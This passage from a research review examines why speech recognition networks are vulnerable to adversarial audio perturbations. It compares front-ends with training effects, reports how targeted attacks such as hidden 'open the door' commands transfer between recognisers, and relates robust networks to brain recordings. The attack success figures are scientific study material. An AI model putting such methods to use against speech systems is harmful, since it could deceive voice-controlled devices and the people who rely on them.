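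Metamers from early stages generally sounded much like the original speech, and people could recognise them. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at late stages, where the metamers sounded like noise.

The early metamers were intelligible to people, so the cochleagram had not discarded the information they need. That information was lost later, in the trained part of the network, which means the ear-like input did not give these networks the invariances of human hearing.

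This fault does not always accompany vulnerability to perturbations. Feather and colleagues found a clear case among image networks when they compared two modified versions of the same design. The two were about equally robust to perturbations, and both were more robust than the original. One version began with filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex, with random noise added to their output during training. The other smoothed its internal signals before reducing the number of samples. People recognised the smoothed network's metamers much more often than those of the network with the cortex-like filters.

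The brain-like first stage, with its added noise, thus made that network harder to fool but did less to make it ignore the same things people ignore. This is some support for the front-end explanation of vulnerability to perturbations, although the noise may account for much of the improvement.

Other networks, like people, mostly could not recognize the metamers of an ordinary network. Many different networks can fit the same training data, and each seems to become insensitive to different changes in the input. However, the metamers of an ordinary speech network carried over to other networks better than those of a comparable image network. Feather and colleagues suggest that the speech networks had more in common because they all began with a cochleagram.

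### Changing the training and keeping the front-end

Feather and colleagues also trained their speech networks adversarially, computing new perturbations at every step. For some networks they perturbed the sound wave, and for others the values of the cochleagram. Both methods made the networks more robust to attack.

This is the most direct evidence against the front-end as the main cause. The cochleagram was the same before and after, so the gain in robustness had to come from the later stages. Dapello and colleagues' results with a noisy cochleagram are consistent with this, since their networks kept much of their robustness when the noise was switched off.

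Adversarial training also made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Perturbing the wave helped in four of five comparisons with an ordinary network. Perturbing the cochleagram helped in every comparison, and by more. Random perturbations of the same size did not help. Perturbing the cochleagram may work better because it exposes the network to a wider range of changes, including some that no real sound could produce. Even so, many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable.

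More robust networks tended to have more recognisable metamers. Across 17 auditory models, the rank correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.63, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. But most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with adversarial training, which scored higher on both measures, and networks without it. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, there was no obvious relationship. Something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but making a network more robust does not reliably do so.

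Full-sized recognisers also become more robust when only their training changes. Nafez and colleagues attacked two versions of Whisper, which use log Mel features, and two recognisers that learn their first stage from raw samples. They generated the perturbations using the public version of each model. The table shows their results averaged over Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

| Recogniser | First stage | WER on clean speech | WER under attack, ordinary fine-tuning | WER under attack, adversarial fine-tuning | WER under attack, full defence |
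|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | Log Mel | 15.6% | 93.4% | 48.4% | 27.5% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | Log Mel | 15.7% | 83.4% | 43.4% | 26.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Learned | 18.3% | 100.4% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| MMS-1B | Learned | 15.9% | 93.1% | 38.0% | 26.4% |

The clean figures are for ordinary fine-tuning. All four recognisers failed almost completely under attack, whichever kind of first stage they had, and all improved greatly with different training. The full defence trains the network on perturbations computed from the public model and from a mixture of both models. It also keeps the network's internal response to an altered recording close to the public model's response to the original.

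The word error rate under the full defence was still between 37 and 49 per cent in the Polish and Portuguese tests when the attacker used a stand-in model. Training greatly reduces the vulnerability of these recognisers but does not remove it.

Shah and Raj ran the opposite experiment, keeping the network design the same and changing the front-end. The difference-of-gammatones front-end forced attackers to add much more noise but did not stop them. A front-end can therefore make an attack easier to notice, even if the louder perturbation still works on the network.

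### Perturbations that fail on an identical copy

If a perturbation exploited only the front-end, it should work on every recogniser with that front-end. Abdullah and colleagues tested this with copies of DeepSpeech that were trained on the same audiobooks and differed only in their random starting state.

The researchers chose 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly. They used Carlini and Wagner's method to make 17,243 altered recordings that caused one copy to output phrases such as "open the door". None of these recordings made another copy produce the target phrase, even among its ten most likely transcripts.

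Abdullah and colleagues next trained copies that also had the same starting state. The perturbations still failed, which they attribute to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors perform the calculations. Another attack method, meant to produce perturbations that carry over more easily, generated 239,968 altered recordings, and none succeeded.

All the copies computed identical features from a given recording, so the difference between success and failure came entirely from what each network had learned.

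The test was strict, however, because a copy might have made many errors without producing the exact phrase required. Abdullah and colleagues also tried easier targets, using the sentence that the attacked copy already ranked as its second most likely transcript. For "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Other copies then produced the target sentence 6.5 per cent of the time with quiet perturbations and 40 per cent with louder ones.

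In their survey, Chen, Zhang and colleagues disputed the broader conclusion. They suspected that the perturbations were too closely fitted to one DeepSpeech model, and argued that the robustness of a perturbation matters more than the similarity of the models. They pointed to CommanderSong, an attack hidden in music and designed to withstand random noise, which transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek's commercial recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues think that iFlytek was probably using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model, in which case the two systems shared much of their training.

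Attacks that use simple signal processing transfer between speech recognition systems far more widely. The hidden commands of Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues probably transfer partly because the systems have similar front-ends.

Similar front-ends explain less convincingly why the "Kenansville" attack worked on so many recognisers, because this attack does change the features. The recognisers may all have failed because none had been trained on recordings with missing frequencies. Comparing recognisers trained on the same speech, with and without a spectral front-end, would distinguish between the two explanations.

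### Shared pretraining and shared weaknesses

Two years after the DeepSpeech tests, *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found that targeted perturbations could carry over after all. It tested recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn from unlabelled speech before fine-tuning, a step called self-supervised pretraining.

The researchers altered 85 recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each a target sentence of similar length. They computed every perturbation on a wav2vec 2.0 model and a HuBERT model together and used a third model to choose the version most likely to carry over to other models. They also switched off random parts of the networks during the search so the perturbation could not depend on a few details. The SNR averaged 30 dB.

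They then played the results to 12 other recognisers. In the table, targeted success is 100 per cent minus the WER against the attacker's sentence, and untargeted success is the WER against the original words, capped at 100 per cent.

| Pretraining of the attacked recogniser | Recognisers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on the same kind of audiobooks as the models used for the attack | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
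| Self-supervised, on other or additional recordings | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The perturbations ruined much of the transcript even on the four recognisers in the last row. Perturbations that only cause errors transfer between recognisers much more readily than those that produce a chosen sentence, so the DeepSpeech tests probably understate how much separate networks have in common.

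Olivier and colleagues ruled out the front-end as the explanation for the pattern in the table. It could have been the cause because the pretrained recognisers all learn their first stage from raw samples, whereas recognisers without pretraining usually start from a spectrogram. To test this, they trained wav2vec 2.0 networks from scratch, with the same type of first stage but no pretraining. Given perturbations from the pretrained models, these networks got at most 11 per cent of the target's characters right. Two unrelated sentences agree on about 15 to 20 per cent, so the attack failed completely. When perturbations were transferred between separately pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models, the figure was 25 to 47 per cent.

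The networks trained from scratch were also less accurate, with WERs of 9.1 and 11.3 per cent. But a pretrained model with a WER of 11.1 per cent was easy to attack, so poor accuracy doesn't explain why they were harder to attack.

Olivier and colleagues explain the result by an overlap in the patterns that networks learn. Low and high frequencies in speech often carry the same information about a word, so two recognisers trained only to transcribe can come to rely on different parts of the signal. A network that has to predict missing speech needs to learn more of the patterns in speech, so separately trained networks of this kind have more in common. A perturbation that changes the shared patterns can then affect more than one of them.

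A precise target should need more overlap than a vague one, and a further test supports this. When Olivier and colleagues tried only to add the word "But" to the start of a transcript, perturbations carried over 18 per cent of the time on average between five small recognisers that had no self-supervised pretraining. The overlap remains a hypothesis, since the researchers did not measure which patterns the networks had learned.

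This account fits Ilyas and colleagues' theory well, because it makes transfer depend on what the networks have learned. It also fits Nafez and colleagues' finding that perturbations still worked on recognisers fine-tuned with up to 1,000 hours of speech, since those recognisers started from the attacked network. Olivier and colleagues also cite earlier work in which MFCC features made transfer less likely. If a shared hand-made front-end were the main source of weakness, one would expect it to make transfer more likely.

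### Which networks respond like the brain?

Researchers can also use brain recordings to compare the effects of front-ends and training. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from 28 people who had listened to 165 two-second natural sounds. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. For each small block of the auditory cortex, they predicted the response to a sound from a weighted sum of the activity in one stage of a network.

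They tested nine public networks and ten of their own. Their baseline was a cochleagram followed by fixed filters designed to imitate the auditory cortex. Most of the networks predicted the brain's responses better than this baseline did, even though seven of the public ones started from a spectrogram and two from raw samples. But some of the most advanced networks did substantially worse than the rest.

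All ten of the researchers' own networks used a cochleagram, but their predictions still depended on training. Networks trained to recognise speech in noise gave better predictions than those trained in quiet, and networks trained to recognise words, speakers and everyday sounds together gave the best. An ear-like front-end was evidently not enough to make a network's later stages resemble the cortex.

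The method is a limited test of the front-end because it reduces the response to each two-second sound to a single number per block of cortex, so it could easily miss the value of precise timing in the auditory nerve. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues) also examined earlier stages of hearing, and found that the layers of advanced speech networks correlated well with neural activity between the auditory nerve and the speech cortex.

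A good match on natural sounds does not rule out a large difference. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) compared an ordinary word-recognition network with one trained on perturbed cochleagrams. The two networks predicted fMRI responses to natural sounds about equally well. Their predictions were also so similar that no recording of the brain's responses to those sounds could have shown which network was better.

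The researchers therefore computed new sounds on which the two networks would disagree. They adjusted the sounds to minimise this total over all the blocks of cortex:

total = Σ [cov(S, R)² + ½(var(S) − V)² + ½(var(R) − V)²]

S and R are the predictions of the standard and robust networks. The first term pushes their covariance towards zero, so that knowing one prediction doesn't help to predict the other. The remaining terms keep the predicted responses varied enough to measure, with a target variance, V, of five times the variance for natural sounds. Some of the resulting sounds resembled speech, and others were clouds of tones or noise.

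Six new listeners heard both kinds of sound in the scanner. The two networks again predicted the brain's responses to natural sounds equally well. On the computed sounds, the standard network's predictions were almost unrelated to the brain's responses, while the robust network did slightly better than it had on natural sounds. The fuller study, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026), found that the robust network had a substantial advantage in every region of the auditory cortex tested, and that natural sounds had completely masked this advantage.

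Part of this large gap may come from how the sounds were made, because a search for disagreement can exploit the standard network's sensitivity by making changes that shift its predictions but not the brain's response. The test is then partly an attack on the standard network. This strengthens the case that the network's later stages respond to things the auditory cortex does not, and adversarial training reduced the problem.

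The finding may also explain why Feather and colleagues, who used only natural sounds, saw no relationship between how recognisable a model's metamers were and how well the model predicted brain activity. The correlation across the whole auditory cortex was −0.06.

Studies of vision partly agree. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models*, found that tiny perturbations disrupted most of the network-based models they tested, even though the models predicted brain responses well. But *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training made such models more robust but less accurate at predicting brain activity. Whether adversarial training makes a network more brain-like may therefore depend on how researchers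 apply it and which sounds or pictures they test with.
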